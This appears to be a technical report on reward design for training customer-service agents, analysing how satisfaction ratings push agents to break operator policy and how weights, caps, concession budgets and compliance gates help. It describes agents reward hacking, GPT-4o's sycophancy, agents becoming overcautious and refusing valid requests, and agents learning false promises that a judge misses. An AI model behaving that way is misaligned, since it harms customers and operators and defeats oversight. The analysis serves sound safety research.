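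The most useful training data for a service agent would be ratings from real customers after a correct refusal. A business could collect these by sending its usual survey to customers whose requests it turned down, though the angriest and the most indifferent may respond at different rates. Ratings after forbidden concessions are harder to get, because a business wouldn't break its own rules just to gather data. It could look for past cases where staff granted such requests by mistake, and compare the ratings with those from similar cases where staff refused.

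## Can weights, caps and budgets hold the satisfaction term in check?

Developers who want to keep the satisfaction term can give it a small weight, cap it, or set a budget for the concessions it encourages. In each case, satisfaction is still one term in a sum, so the reward for a good rating can exceed the penalty for breaking a rule if the other terms are too weak.

### Why a small weight may not help

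Lowering w looks like the simplest remedy. In the break-even condition, cutting w from 1 to 0.1 reduces the value of the blender customer's better rating from 0.75 to 0.075. A penalty of 0.5 then deters the refund if the judge catches more than 15% of violations.

GRPO undermines this, because it divides the summed reward by its standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive the weight that each term ends up with:

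effective weight = chosen weight × (term's standard deviation / sum's standard deviation)

Both standard deviations are calculated within the group of attempts, so a term that barely varies there has little influence. If the judge deducts only 0.2 from a compliance score of 1 for the forbidden refund, a group of three refusals and one refund has a standard deviation of 0.087 for compliance and 0.325 for satisfaction. Satisfaction then counts almost four times as much, even if the developer gives both the same weight.

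If the judge misses the refund, the compliance term doesn't vary. When satisfaction is the only term that varies, its effective weight is 1 whether the developer chose 1 or 0.01. A small weight therefore offers no protection in the groups where the judge fails.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the weight on a reward for real users' approval. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users, each with at least a million prompts.

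| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot said goodbye more often because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. At the highest weight, it sometimes answered unclear messages with one farewell after another. The lower weight avoided this repetition and most of the loss in helpfulness.

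Safety didn't get the same protection, since the safety score fell by a similar amount at both weights. One possible reason is that the model predicting hearts sometimes penalized valid refusals, because users seldom reward a refusal even when it is right. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of its training data, with little effect. Their chatbot had no operator policy to follow, and their training method picked the best of four replies instead of using GRPO, so the figures don't carry over directly to service agents.

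### How added rewards weakened a safeguard in GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, another post about the update, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

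Adding a reward can weaken the existing ones even if nobody lowers their weights. If a developer adds a second, independent term with the same variance as the first, the standard deviation of the sum grows by a factor of √2. After normalization, the first term's effective weight falls from 1 to 0.71. With three such additions, it falls to 0.5. OpenAI doesn't describe how it combines its rewards, so this is only one possible explanation for the weakening. It also doesn't say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback.

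Automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. A company that judges a service agent mainly by satisfaction ratings could make the same mistake, because those ratings may rise as the agent gives in to customers.

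### Normalizing each reward separately

Developers can keep a highly variable reward from drowning out the others by normalizing each one before adding them. In the group with three equal refusals and one forbidden refund, satisfaction then gives the refund an advantage of +1.73. Compliance gives it −1.73 if the judge catches it, however small the deduction. If the judge catches a share d of violations, the refund's average advantage is

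1.73 × (w_S − d·w_C)

where w_S and w_C are the weights on satisfaction and compliance. A heavier weight can now make up for poor detection. If compliance has five times the weight of satisfaction, the judge only needs to catch more than 20% of violations. When developers add the rewards first, no penalty helps in such groups unless the judge catches at least half.

But normalization also magnifies the judge's errors. If the judge scores three correct refusals at 1 and a fourth at 0.99 for no good reason, the fourth gets a compliance advantage of −1.73.

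*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, the sales-agent study from Meituan and several universities, tests a related method called Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment (DuCA). DuCA computes one advantage for individual turns, based on repetition, length and style, and another for the whole conversation, based on whether the simulated buyer bought something and whether the agent followed the rules. It normalizes the two separately and then adds them.

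| Method | Conversations ending in a sale | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 22.23% | 59.11 |
| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 |
| GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately | 22.51% | 68.53 |
| DuCA without separate normalization | 24.13% | 64.09 |
| DuCA | 24.44% | 66.72 |

Separate normalization raised DuCA's compliance score by 2.6 points without reducing sales. GDPO's agent complied even better but sold less. This may be partly because DuCA combines sales and compliance in the same conversation-level reward, where a large bonus for a sale can still outweigh compliance. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the two methods also differ in other ways.

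The large reward in this study is for sales, not satisfaction. A sale benefits the business, while a forbidden refund costs it money. The results therefore support separate normalization as a way to protect a compliance score, but they don't show that it would stop a service agent from giving in to customers.

### Fixed weights favour the easiest reward

Even when every reward measures something worthwhile, the agent may pursue the easiest one. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve math problems, with equal weights on accuracy, format and length. Within five training steps, its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while its accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. It had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which score 2 of the 3 points.

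When rewards are added together, a correct answer with bad formatting and a wrong answer with good formatting can get the same total. Once wrong but well-formatted answers filled most groups, few correct ones remained for training to reinforce. Equal weights on satisfaction and compliance would likewise give one point both to an agent that delights the customer by breaking a rule and to one that keeps the rule and gets the lowest rating.

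Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or have stopped improving. For one 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% with adaptive weights. The format score was lower with adaptive weights (70.2) than with fixed ones (94.4).

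For a service agent, this remedy could make things worse. In mathematics, the lagging reward was accuracy, which mattered most. With customers who accept only a refund, the lagging reward would be satisfaction, because even correct refusals get low ratings. The method would then put more weight on satisfaction and encourage the agent to concede. Developers can specify in advance which rewards should count more, but that preference would have to be strong enough to outweigh the automatic adjustment.

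### Capping the rating

A cap replaces the rating S in the reward with

min(S, c)

so that anything above c earns nothing extra. The blender customer rates the refund 1.0 and a refusal 0.25. A cap of 0.5 reduces the gap from 0.75 to 0.25, and a cap of 0.25 closes it.

Under GRPO, the difference between these two caps is larger than it looks. In a group with three equal refusals and one undetected refund, a cap of 0.5 still leaves the refund ahead, so its advantage remains +1.73. With a cap of 0.25, all four attempts earn the same and every advantage is zero. If the judge detects the refund, even a tiny penalty gives it −1.73. Its average advantage is therefore

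−1.73 × d

which is negative even if the judge catches only one violation in ten. A sufficiently low cap can thus make up for poor detection, which a heavier penalty could not do.

Refusals usually vary in quality, though. In the earlier group, three refusals earn 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and the concession earns 1.0. The next table shows how large the penalty must be to make the concession's advantage negative when the judge detects the concession.

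| Cap | Concession after cap | Average refusal after cap | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The cap should be no higher than the rating of the best refusal, here 0.5. If it is higher, an undetected concession earns more than anything the agent is allowed to do. With the cap at 0.5, the best refusal earns as much as an undetected concession and more than a concession that the judge penalizes. But the cap alone never makes refusing better than conceding, so the developer still needs some penalty for concessions.

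Using one cap for all cases also removes much of the reason to serve customers well. Suppose a customer returns the blender on day 12, when a refund is allowed. An agent that pays it promptly might get a 5, and one that first asks several needless questions might get a 2. With a cap of 0.25, both ratings earn the same reward. A database check can't distinguish the two agents either, because both paid the refund. The cap also gives the agent no reason to improve a refusal from a 2 to a 4, although encouraging better refusals was one of the main arguments for rewarding satisfaction.

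A single cap also doesn't suit every customer. Suppose a flexible customer rates a good refusal 0.75 and a rigid one rates it 0.25. With a cap of 0.75, the agent can still gain up to 0.5 by giving in to the rigid customer. Lowering the cap to 0.25 removes that gain but stops the agent from learning how to satisfy the flexible customer.

Developers could instead set a cap for each type of case and leave valid claims uncapped. They could set each cap at the best rating an always-refusing agent gets in several attempts at the same case. They would have to repeat this as the agent improves. They also need to know which claims are valid, which is easier in a simulation, where they write the cases themselves, than in real service logs.

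### What experiments with caps have found

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a cap on a reward for human preference. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small chat model, using rewards from a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. Without a cap, the reward kept rising while a separate judge rated the replies worse and worse. Lower caps reduced this problem.

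The type of limit made a large difference. Fu and colleagues also tried keeping each reward within one standard deviation of the running average. The model trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 0% against its starting version on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat. This is probably because the running average rises with the rewards, which raises the limit as the model exploits them.

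Fu and colleagues' own method subtracts the reward of a reference reply and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at high values. The model trained this way won 70.8% of the same comparisons. The method helped less with GRPO than with training algorithms that use a critic, a second network that predicts future rewards. They think much of the benefit comes from a more stable critic, and GRPO has no critic.

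A sigmoid would also be a poor substitute for a cap in service training, because it compresses high ratings but never makes them equal. A concession rated 5 still gets a higher reward than a refusal rated 2. In a group with three equal refusals and one undetected concession, the concession's advantage would still be +1.73.

Another way to choose a limit is to find the reward level above which replies get worse. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies this idea, which it credits to earlier work by Moskovitz and colleagues. It finds the level by training a model to maximize the reward and separately measuring the quality of the replies. Later training aims for that level instead of the maximum.

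For a service agent, the limit would be the satisfaction level at which violations start to rise. But this method limits the average reward, so an agent could stay within the limit by pleasing some customers with forbidden refunds and treating others badly. A cap on the reward for each dialogue prevents the agent from offsetting high scores with low ones.

None of these experiments includes an operator policy or a count of broken service rules. For now, the case for capping simulated satisfaction rests on the arithmetic and on results from general chat.

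### A budget for concessions

Instead of limiting the rating, a developer can limit how often the agent concedes. Gao and colleagues do this for vouchers in InteractCS-RL, their food-delivery training system. They treat training as a constrained problem:

maximize J_R, subject to J_C ≤ δ

J_R is the average reward from ratings and principles, J_C is the average cost, and δ is the budget. If each voucher costs one unit, J_C is the voucher rate and δ is the 30% target.

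A standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a price:

L = J_R − λ(J_C − δ)

The agent tries to maximize L. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty it receives for each voucher. If the budget restricts the agent at the end of training, λ also roughly equals the extra reward one more voucher would bring.

The simplest rule changes λ in proportion to the latest overspend. This tends to make the voucher rate swing up and down, because λ keeps rising until the agent is back within budget, and by then it may be too high. Gao and colleagues therefore use a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Engineers use such controllers to hold a temperature or speed at a set value. If e is the current voucher rate minus the target, the new price is

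λ_new = λ + K_P·e + K_I·(sum of all e so far) + K_D·(change in e)

The first correction responds to the current budget overrun, the second to overruns that persist, and the third to whether the rate is rising or falling. K_P, K_I and K_D set their respective strengths. The penalty weight starts at 0 and stays between 0 and 5.

The loop works as follows:

1. The agent completes a batch of dialogues, and the program calculates the share with a voucher.
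2. The program subtracts the target from that share to get e.
3. The controller calculates the new λ.
4. The program subtracts λ from the reward of every turn that issues a voucher, and then normalizes the rewards.

In an invented example with K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.07 and no derivative term, the voucher rates in three successive batches are 50%, 45% and 25%. Against a 30% target, the errors are 0.20, 0.15 and −0.05, and λ rises from 0 to 0.054, then 0.109 and then 0.120. λ still rises after the third batch, when the agent is below the target, because the sum of errors includes the earlier overspending. Including past errors corrects a persistent excess, but it can also push the voucher rate too low for a while.

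### Did the controller work?

With the harder customers, the 7B agent had a voucher rate of 30.8% and a rating of 2.74 under the full controller, compared with 24.6% and 2.52 under the fixed penalty. When Gao and colleagues replaced the PID controller with a basic update, the voucher rate swung during training and ended at 34.5%.

The difference between 34.5% and 30.8% is about nine dialogues out of 240, which could easily be chance. The comparison with the fixed penalty is also hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues don't say how large that penalty was. A smaller one might have brought the agent close to 30% with a better rating. The controller's clearest benefit is that developers can choose a voucher rate without finding the right penalty by trial and error.

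The training curves for the 20% and 30% targets show this better. Both agents issued many vouchers at first, cut back during the first 40 steps as the penalty rose, and then began to issue more again. The agent with the 30% target levelled off just below it, and its penalty stayed low after the first peak. The agent with the 20% target reached that limit around step 60, and the controller raised the penalty sharply a second time, which brought the rate back down.

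In the 30% run, the voucher rate stayed below the target with almost no penalty. If vouchers had still earned the agent much more reward, it would have raised the rate to the limit and the penalty would have stayed high. The low penalty fits the earlier finding that vouchers did little for these customers' ratings. The principles in the reward, or habits the agent formed during the first peak, may have kept the rate down.

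A budget met in training may not hold for other customers. With the easier customers, the 7B agent issued vouchers in 34.6% of dialogues, though with only 240 dialogues the true rate could still be 30%. The controller stops working when training ends, so it can't stop the agent from overspending if real customers complain about different things or negotiate differently.

Another weakness is that InteractCS-RL subtracts the λ-weighted penalty before normalizing. Girgis and colleagues warn against this order when a multiplier enforces a limit. The standard deviation then depends on λ, so changing λ also changes how strongly the other rewards count.

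Girgis and colleagues compared this order with normalizing each term first. In a driving simulation, they trained models to stay within the drivable area in at least 99% of cases. Models that summed first reached 88.7% on realistic test scenes, even though the multiplier for this rule rose almost to its maximum. Models that normalized first reached 92.8%.

In a simple grid world, summing first had the opposite effect, and the agent almost never broke the rules even though its budget allowed some violations and the multipliers were small. The same flaw can make a limit too loose or too strict. Girgis and colleagues didn't test customer service, but normalizing the voucher penalty separately would be a simple change to try in InteractCS-RL.

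### Who gets the vouchers?

A budget limits how many concessions the agent makes but not who receives them. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the satisfaction weight is 1. A patient customer who sends a photo of a cold meal is entitled to a voucher, and would rate the service 3 without one and 4 with one, a gain of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. Another customer has no evidence but complains loudly and will take any compensation. They would rate the service 1 without a voucher and 4 with one, a gain of 0.75.

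With a penalty of 0.5 per voucher, the agent gets more reward by giving the voucher to the loud customer and refusing the patient one. Raising the penalty makes the patient customer even less likely to get one.

The agent gains most from giving vouchers to customers who are very unhappy without one and easily satisfied with one. The customers who benefit therefore aren't necessarily the most rigid. A Rigid Pursuit customer rejects vouchers, so giving one brings little reward.

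*Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) describes a similar limitation in control problems. A single multiplier responds to the average violation in a batch, so it doesn't show which attempts broke the limit or by how much. The paper adds a ranking of the attempts to supply that information. InteractCS-RL applies its penalty only to turns that issue a voucher, but the penalty is the same whether or not the voucher is justified.

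The principles in InteractCS-RL's reward can partly correct this. In the published example of a coupon offered too early, the judge's scores gave the agent 0.75 less than for a good refusal. A deduction of that size would cancel the gain from the loud customer's better rating. But the protection for customers with a valid claim would then come from the judge's scores, and the budget would add nothing to it. Gao and colleagues report how many vouchers their agents issued but not how many went to customers with a valid claim.

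A voucher budget can even encourage false promises, because as λ rises, promising compensation becomes more attractive relative to paying it.

Developers could set a budget for violations instead. Each dialogue would have a cost of 1 if the judge finds a forbidden refund, an unjustified voucher or a false promise, and the target might be 1%. Girgis and colleagues use yes-or-no costs of this kind. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar limit to the part of a reward that a model exploits. It identifies that part from examples of bad behaviour, caps it at 10% to 20% of its original level, and enforces the cap with a multiplier.

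A violation budget would distinguish a deserved voucher from an undeserved one, but it depends on how many violations the judge catches. If the judge catches a quarter of them, a measured rate of 1% means a true rate of 4%. The agent may also learn to replace violations the judge catches with ones the judge misses. The measured rate would then fall and the controller would lower the penalty on violations, even if the agent was breaking the rules as often as before.

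## Does it work to pay for satisfaction only when the rules were kept?

A gate multiplies the rating by a measure of compliance, so satisfaction and rule-keeping are no longer separate terms in one sum. Under a hard gate, the reward is

R = S if the compliance judge passes the dialogue, and 0 if it doesn't

Under a soft gate, it is

R = S·(a + (1 − a)g)

The compliance score g runs from 0 for a full violation to 1 for full compliance. The floor a is the share of the rating that the agent keeps after a full violation. In a hard gate, a is 0 and g can only be 0 or 1.

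The blender customer rates a forbidden refund 1.0 and a refusal 0.25. If the judge detects the refund, a hard gate multiplies its rating by zero, so the refund earns nothing however high the rating, and refusing earns more. A subtracted penalty is less robust. With a weight of 1 on satisfaction, a penalty of 1 outweighs the 0.75 gap between the two ratings. If the developer later doubles the weight, the gap becomes 1.5 and the same penalty is too small.

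A sum of scores can still work like a gate if the threshold or penalty is set high enough. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026), which discusses controls that approve or block an agent's actions, gives an example with three scores between 0 and 1 that must total at least 2.5. A zero on any of them guarantees failure, because the other two can total at most 2. Similarly, a penalty larger than any possible gap between satisfaction ratings makes every detected violation a net loss. The practical advantage of a gate is that the developer doesn't have to work out how large the penalty must be.

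### The floor of a soft gate

With a floor of 0.4, a soft gate gives the refund a reward of 0.4 even if the judge marks it as a full violation. The refusal gets 0.25, so conceding scores higher. In a GRPO group with three equal refusals, the detected refund gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as without a gate. If the developer subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the gate reduces the refund's advantage from 0.56 to 0.11, which is still positive.

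Refusing earns more reward than conceding only if the floor is lower than the refusal's rating divided by the concession's rating, which is 0.25 here. The judge also has to catch enough violations. The table shows the share of violations it must exceed when a concession gets the top rating and the judge never marks a correct refusal as a violation.

| Floor a | Refusal rated 0.25 | Refusal rated 0.75 |
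|---|---|---|
| 0 (hard gate) | 75% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 94% | 31% |
| 0.4 | out of reach | 42% |

The same floor can therefore be harmless with customers who accept a good explanation and useless with those who don't.

### How many mistakes a hard gate can tolerate

A hard gate pays the full rating for any violation the judge misses. If the judge misses a share m of the refunds, the refund earns m on average, so the judge must catch more than 75% of them. It must do better still if it sometimes fails correct refusals. If f is the share of refusals it wrongly fails, refusing earns more only when

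m·S_c < (1 − f)·S_r

With f at 20%, the refusal earns 0.2 on average and the judge must catch more than 80% of the refunds.

These thresholds compare average rewards, so they apply to training without GRPO's normalization. With normalization, a judge whose only mistakes are missed violations still needs to catch just over half of the violations when each group has three equally rewarded refusals and one concession.

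In *PROBE* (2026), a study of policy audits for tool-using agents, two authors checked a language-model judge by hand in 207 cases. The judge caught 38 of the 42 real violations (90%) but also failed 121 of the 165 compliant cases (73%). If a judge had these error rates in the blender case, a concession would earn 0.10 on average and a refusal only 0.07. Because of these false alarms, the agent would learn to concede even though the judge misses few violations.

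A hard gate also fails when customers give refusals the lowest rating. The usual scaling turns a rating of 1 out of 5 into a reward of 0, so a correct refusal gets the same reward as a detected violation. An undetected violation then always gets a higher reward than a refusal. Dividing the rating by 5 instead helps a little, because the refusal then gets 0.2.

Subtracting a penalty for a detected violation helps more than only withholding the reward. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes both versions for agents with a spending limit. One gate withholds the task reward from any attempt that overspends, and another adds a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 1, a blender refund earns m − (1 − m) on average, and the judge only has to catch more than 37.5% of refunds. This again assumes the developer doesn't normalize rewards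 within each group.

### A support agent trained with a soft gate

Researchers at T-Tech ran the most detailed test of a gate in customer service. They trained an agent to answer questions about a bank's referral programme, which gives customers bonuses for inviting friends. The agent can look up records but can't pay bonuses or change anything, so any concession it makes is verbal.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* combines factual precision and coverage as the core of its reward. Precision measures how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its statements. Coverage measures how many of the verified facts in a human operator's reply also appear in the agent's answer. The reward includes no satisfaction rating, so the study is evidence about gates but doesn't test a gate on satisfaction.

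Precision and coverage can't enforce every rule. For example, the agent may see the bonus that the inviter will receive while it is talking to the invited friend. Telling the friend the amount would be accurate, but the rules forbid it. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by

0.4 + 0.6g

A judge set g by checking several answers to the same customer against the rules in the agent's instructions. Later versions changed the core of the reward or how violations were scored.

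| Reward | Flagged answers | Customer's need addressed | Replies that give an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Gate | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Gate, with style and intent instead of coverage | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.2% |
| Gate, with more emphasis on precision | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Emphasis on precision, with weighted checks instead of g | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |

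The first two rows isolate the effect of the gate. The gate cut the share of flagged answers by more than a third, and the agent answered more often, so the improvement didn't come from withholding answers. However, an answer is flagged if it breaks a rule or contains an unsupported or distorted claim, and the published figures for this comparison don't separate the two.

With a floor of 0.4, a full violation wins only if it raises the core reward to more than 2.5 times that of a compliant answer. The floor worked here because revealing a forbidden bonus probably adds little to precision or coverage. It would fail in the blender case, where the refund's rating is four times the refusal's.

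T-Tech later replaced the judge's overall score g with ten specific checks. Professional assessors had reviewed 674 answers, and the researchers turned the assessors' comments into 14 candidate checks. They kept the ten that the agent failed in more than 5% of dialogues and clearly more often than human operators did. Each check has a weight between 0.1 and 0.5. The gate stayed multiplicative and kept its floor of 0.4, but g became 1 minus the total weight of the failed checks, with a further deduction for missing what the customer needed.

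With the weighted checks, an agent that commits a single serious violation, such as a forbidden disclosure, keeps 70% of its reward. That penalty was enough to cut flagged answers from 12.3% to 8.1%. The new version also rewarded the agent directly for meeting the customer's need, which may explain much of the improvement on that measure.

The minimum coverage score for honest refusals would also be useful in satisfaction rewards. If the agent honestly says that it can't answer a request, and a simple rule recognizes the request as unanswerable, coverage counts as at least 0.5. This raises the reward for a well-supported refusal from 0.3 to at least 0.65, before the gate and other adjustments. If the blender shop gave every correct refusal a score of at least 0.5, a hard gate's judge would have to catch only half of the refunds instead of three quarters.

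The judge that produced the flags in the table also makes mistakes. In a test on 1,025 answers, it caught 74% of the answers in which at least one human reviewer had seen an error, and 83% of its flags matched such an error. The researchers' audit found that some of the mismatches were the reviewers' mistakes. This judge evaluated the trained agents, and a separate one set g. But if the judge that set g had a catch rate of 74%, it would fall just short of what the blender case requires, even without false alarms.

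### Better style, worse results

The third row of the table comes closest to putting a reward for pleasing replies behind a gate. The researchers replaced coverage with a mix of style, which counted for 70%, and how well the answer met the customer's need. The style score compared the answer's structure, detail and tone with templates based on operators' replies. They left precision and the gate unchanged. Flagged answers rose from 17.2% to 23.5%, so the gate didn't prevent a less factual reward from making the answers worse. A developer who put a satisfaction rating behind the same gate would have reason to expect a similar result, although satisfaction isn't the same as style.

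A judge's preference for an answer's structure and tone was a poor guide to whether the agent could handle the conversation. The judge, which was calibrated against human preferences, chose the style-trained agent's answers over the final agent's in 74.2% of offline comparisons, excluding ties. But when T-Tech tried both agents on real customers for nine days, the style-trained agent closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, and the final agent closed 84.4%. Experts found critical errors in 2.8% of the style-trained agent's conversations and 0.9% of the final agent's.

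The final agent used the weighted checks and an extra factor that penalized very long or malformed outputs. T-Tech compared it with the bank's existing rule-based bot in an eight-day randomized test, with about 17,500 conversations in each group.

| Measure | Existing bot | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Customers back within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
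| Mean customer satisfaction (1–5) | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The drop in repeat contacts suggests that the agent did more than end conversations early, although a closed conversation may still leave the customer's problem unsolved. Operators also spent 30.4% less time per customer. Experts reviewed 722 conversation segments and found a critical error in 0.7% of them.

Satisfaction fell slightly, but the decrease wasn't statistically significant, and only about one customer in ten gave a rating. The test also compared two complete systems, which differed in their language model, tools and knowledge base. The test shows that an agent trained with a gated reward can work well in practice, but the evidence for the gate itself comes from the offline comparison.

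### Multiplying instead of adding in a shopping agent

*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares an additive reward with a multiplicative one more directly. In a simulated version of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, an agent searches for a product that matches a shopper's request. In some settings, the agent has to ask a simulated shopper for missing details, and in some it also sees a profile of the shopper's preferences.

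The additive reward averages how well the product matches the required attributes, options and price limit, and multiplies that average by how well the category fits. The multiplicative reward multiplies all of these scores together. Suppose a request lists six attributes and options plus a price limit, and the agent picks a product that meets everything except the limit. The additive reward is 6/7, or 0.86, and the multiplicative reward is zero.

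The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on each reward. The table shows how often the trained agents chose a product that met every requirement.

| Setting | Untrained | Additive | Multiplicative | Imitation, then multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 14.1% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 38.9% |
| Dialogue | 6.5% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 35.5% |
| Single request with profile | 17.2% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 57.3% |
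| Dialogue with profile | 13.6% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 34.4% |

The multiplicative reward did better in three of the four settings. It made no difference in the fourth, which combined dialogue with a profile and most resembles a real service conversation. The researchers say multiplication helps because it directs training to the weakest requirement.

The price limit is closest to a compliance rule here, since a product either meets it or doesn't. Among the attempts that ended with a recommendation, the multiplicative reward raised the share within the limit by only 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Most of the benefit therefore came from matching attributes and options better. All the requirements also serve the shopper, so the agent never has to disappoint the customer to keep a rule.

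### Gates in other training rewards

*ArGen* (2025) combines a gate with penalties. It trains a medical assistant with GRPO and a written policy that a program can apply. A scope factor can remove the whole reward for a reply outside the assistant's field, while a severity penalty is subtracted for harmful content. A shop could similarly withhold the whole reward for a forbidden refund and deduct smaller amounts for lesser faults.

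*CARE* (2026) multiplies a general quality score by several yes-or-no checks that guard against reward hacking, so failing any one of them brings the reward to zero. But false alarms add up across the checks. If each of ten independent checks wrongly fails 5% of good dialogues, about 40% of good dialogues get no reward. T-Tech's weighted checks avoid this because one false alarm removes only part of the reward.

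*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) uses its checks as a gate that accepts or rejects whole groups of attempts, not as part of the reward. Adding the same checks to the reward as a score worked less well on the two tasks where the researchers compared the methods. On one of those tasks, revising paragraphs, the model trained with the added score stopped making any revisions.

When a rule is a number, developers may not need to make the reward conditional on keeping it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, train a seller on the profit from its deals and give it a negative reward if it goes below its minimum price. But that reward doesn't include buyer satisfaction, so the seller has less incentive to break the rule than it would if it were rewarded for pleasing buyers.

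None of these studies makes the reward for a simulated customer's rating depend on whether the agent followed the operator policy. Gao and colleagues do reward such ratings, but they add them to the compliance scores.

### Few rewarded dialogues early in training

A hard gate can leave a badly behaved agent with nothing to learn from. If the agent breaks a rule in 80% of its attempts, 41% of groups of four contain only violations. When the judge catches them all, every reward in the group is zero, and so is every advantage. With groups of eight, the share containing only violations falls to 17%.

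When all four attempts in a group fully violate the rules, a soft gate still gives them different rewards. The best-rated attempt gets the highest reward, and it may be the one that gave away the most. It is better for the agent to learn nothing from such a group.

Li and Shi (2026) measured the general problem in *RLVP*, using a chain of file-handling tasks where only the final result earned credit. In 65% of training steps, every attempt failed and the model learned nothing. Giving credit for intermediate steps that a program could verify cut that share to 8%. A service agent could get similar credit for looking up the order and the relevant rule before it answers.

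Credit helps only if the agent sometimes takes the right step. In another of their tasks, the agent had to request access before writing to a file, and it never did so on its own. Every method that relied only on rewards failed, but adding one demonstration led to perfect results on new cases. In the last column of the ShopSimulator table, imitation followed by the multiplicative reward gave the best results in every setting, which also supports starting with examples. For service agents, those examples should include polite, correct refusals, because copying ordinary service logs can also teach premature concessions.

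### Refusing valid claims to be safe

An agent might refuse everything to avoid the gate's zeros. In principle, the rating discourages this. If the blender customer returns the product on day 12, a refund earns 1.0, while a wrongful refusal earns only 0.25 even if the judge doesn't count it as a violation. Refusing would earn a higher reward on average only if the judge wrongly failed more than 75% of valid refunds.

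A hard gate may make an agent too generous when it is unsure whether a claim is valid. Suppose the claim has a probability q of being valid. With a perfect judge, paying the claim earns an average reward of q and refusing earns 0.25, so paying is better whenever the claim is more than 25% likely to be valid. A penalty for detected violations raises this threshold. If each one subtracts 1 point, the average reward for paying falls to 2q − 1, and paying is better only when the claim is more than 62.5% likely to be valid.

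Experiments with other rewards show that agents can become much too cautious. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, Yu (2026) used a program based on a written policy to label an agent's own attempts, then trained the agent to favour successful attempts without violations over attempts that broke the policy. On airline tasks from τ²-bench, the trained agent made no booking changes in 60 simulations. Its success rate was still 31.7%, because leaving the database unchanged is sometimes correct, so the problem wasn't visible from the success rate alone.

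In banking tasks, where text is planted to trick the agent into forbidden actions, permitted money transfers fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts. This happened partly because the program had rejected the only successful transfers in the training data, even though the user had asked for them. That left the agent with no approved transfer to learn from.

Li and Shi saw a similar collapse on airline tasks. When they added penalties based on generic rules, such as confirming before acting, the agent soon stopped making the calls that could break those rules. Penalties based on the airline's own procedures avoided this, but the agent still did no better on average than one trained on task success alone.

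Yu recommends that training data show each restricted action in both permitted and forbidden situations. For the blender shop, this means including the same refund request on day 12 and on day 44. Yu also recommends first running the checker on the untrained agent's attempts to look for valid requests that the checker rejects. The compliance judge should also fail wrongful refusals, so that refusing a valid claim gets no reward.

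Balancing the examples may not be enough. Yu limited the number of negative examples for each tool, which improved results on office tasks, but the agent still completed none of the travel tasks that required it to change something.

### Learning what the judge misses

A judge can have a high average catch rate and still miss most violations of one kind. Suppose it catches 95% of forbidden refunds but only 40% of false promises. A customer who is 90% sure of getting the money gives a false promise an average rating of 0.925. Under a hard gate, the false promise then earns an average reward of 0.56, compared with 0.25 for an honest refusal and 0.05 for a forbidden refund. If the untrained agent mostly pays forbidden refunds, the judge's catch rate is high before training, then falls as the agent learns to make false promises instead.

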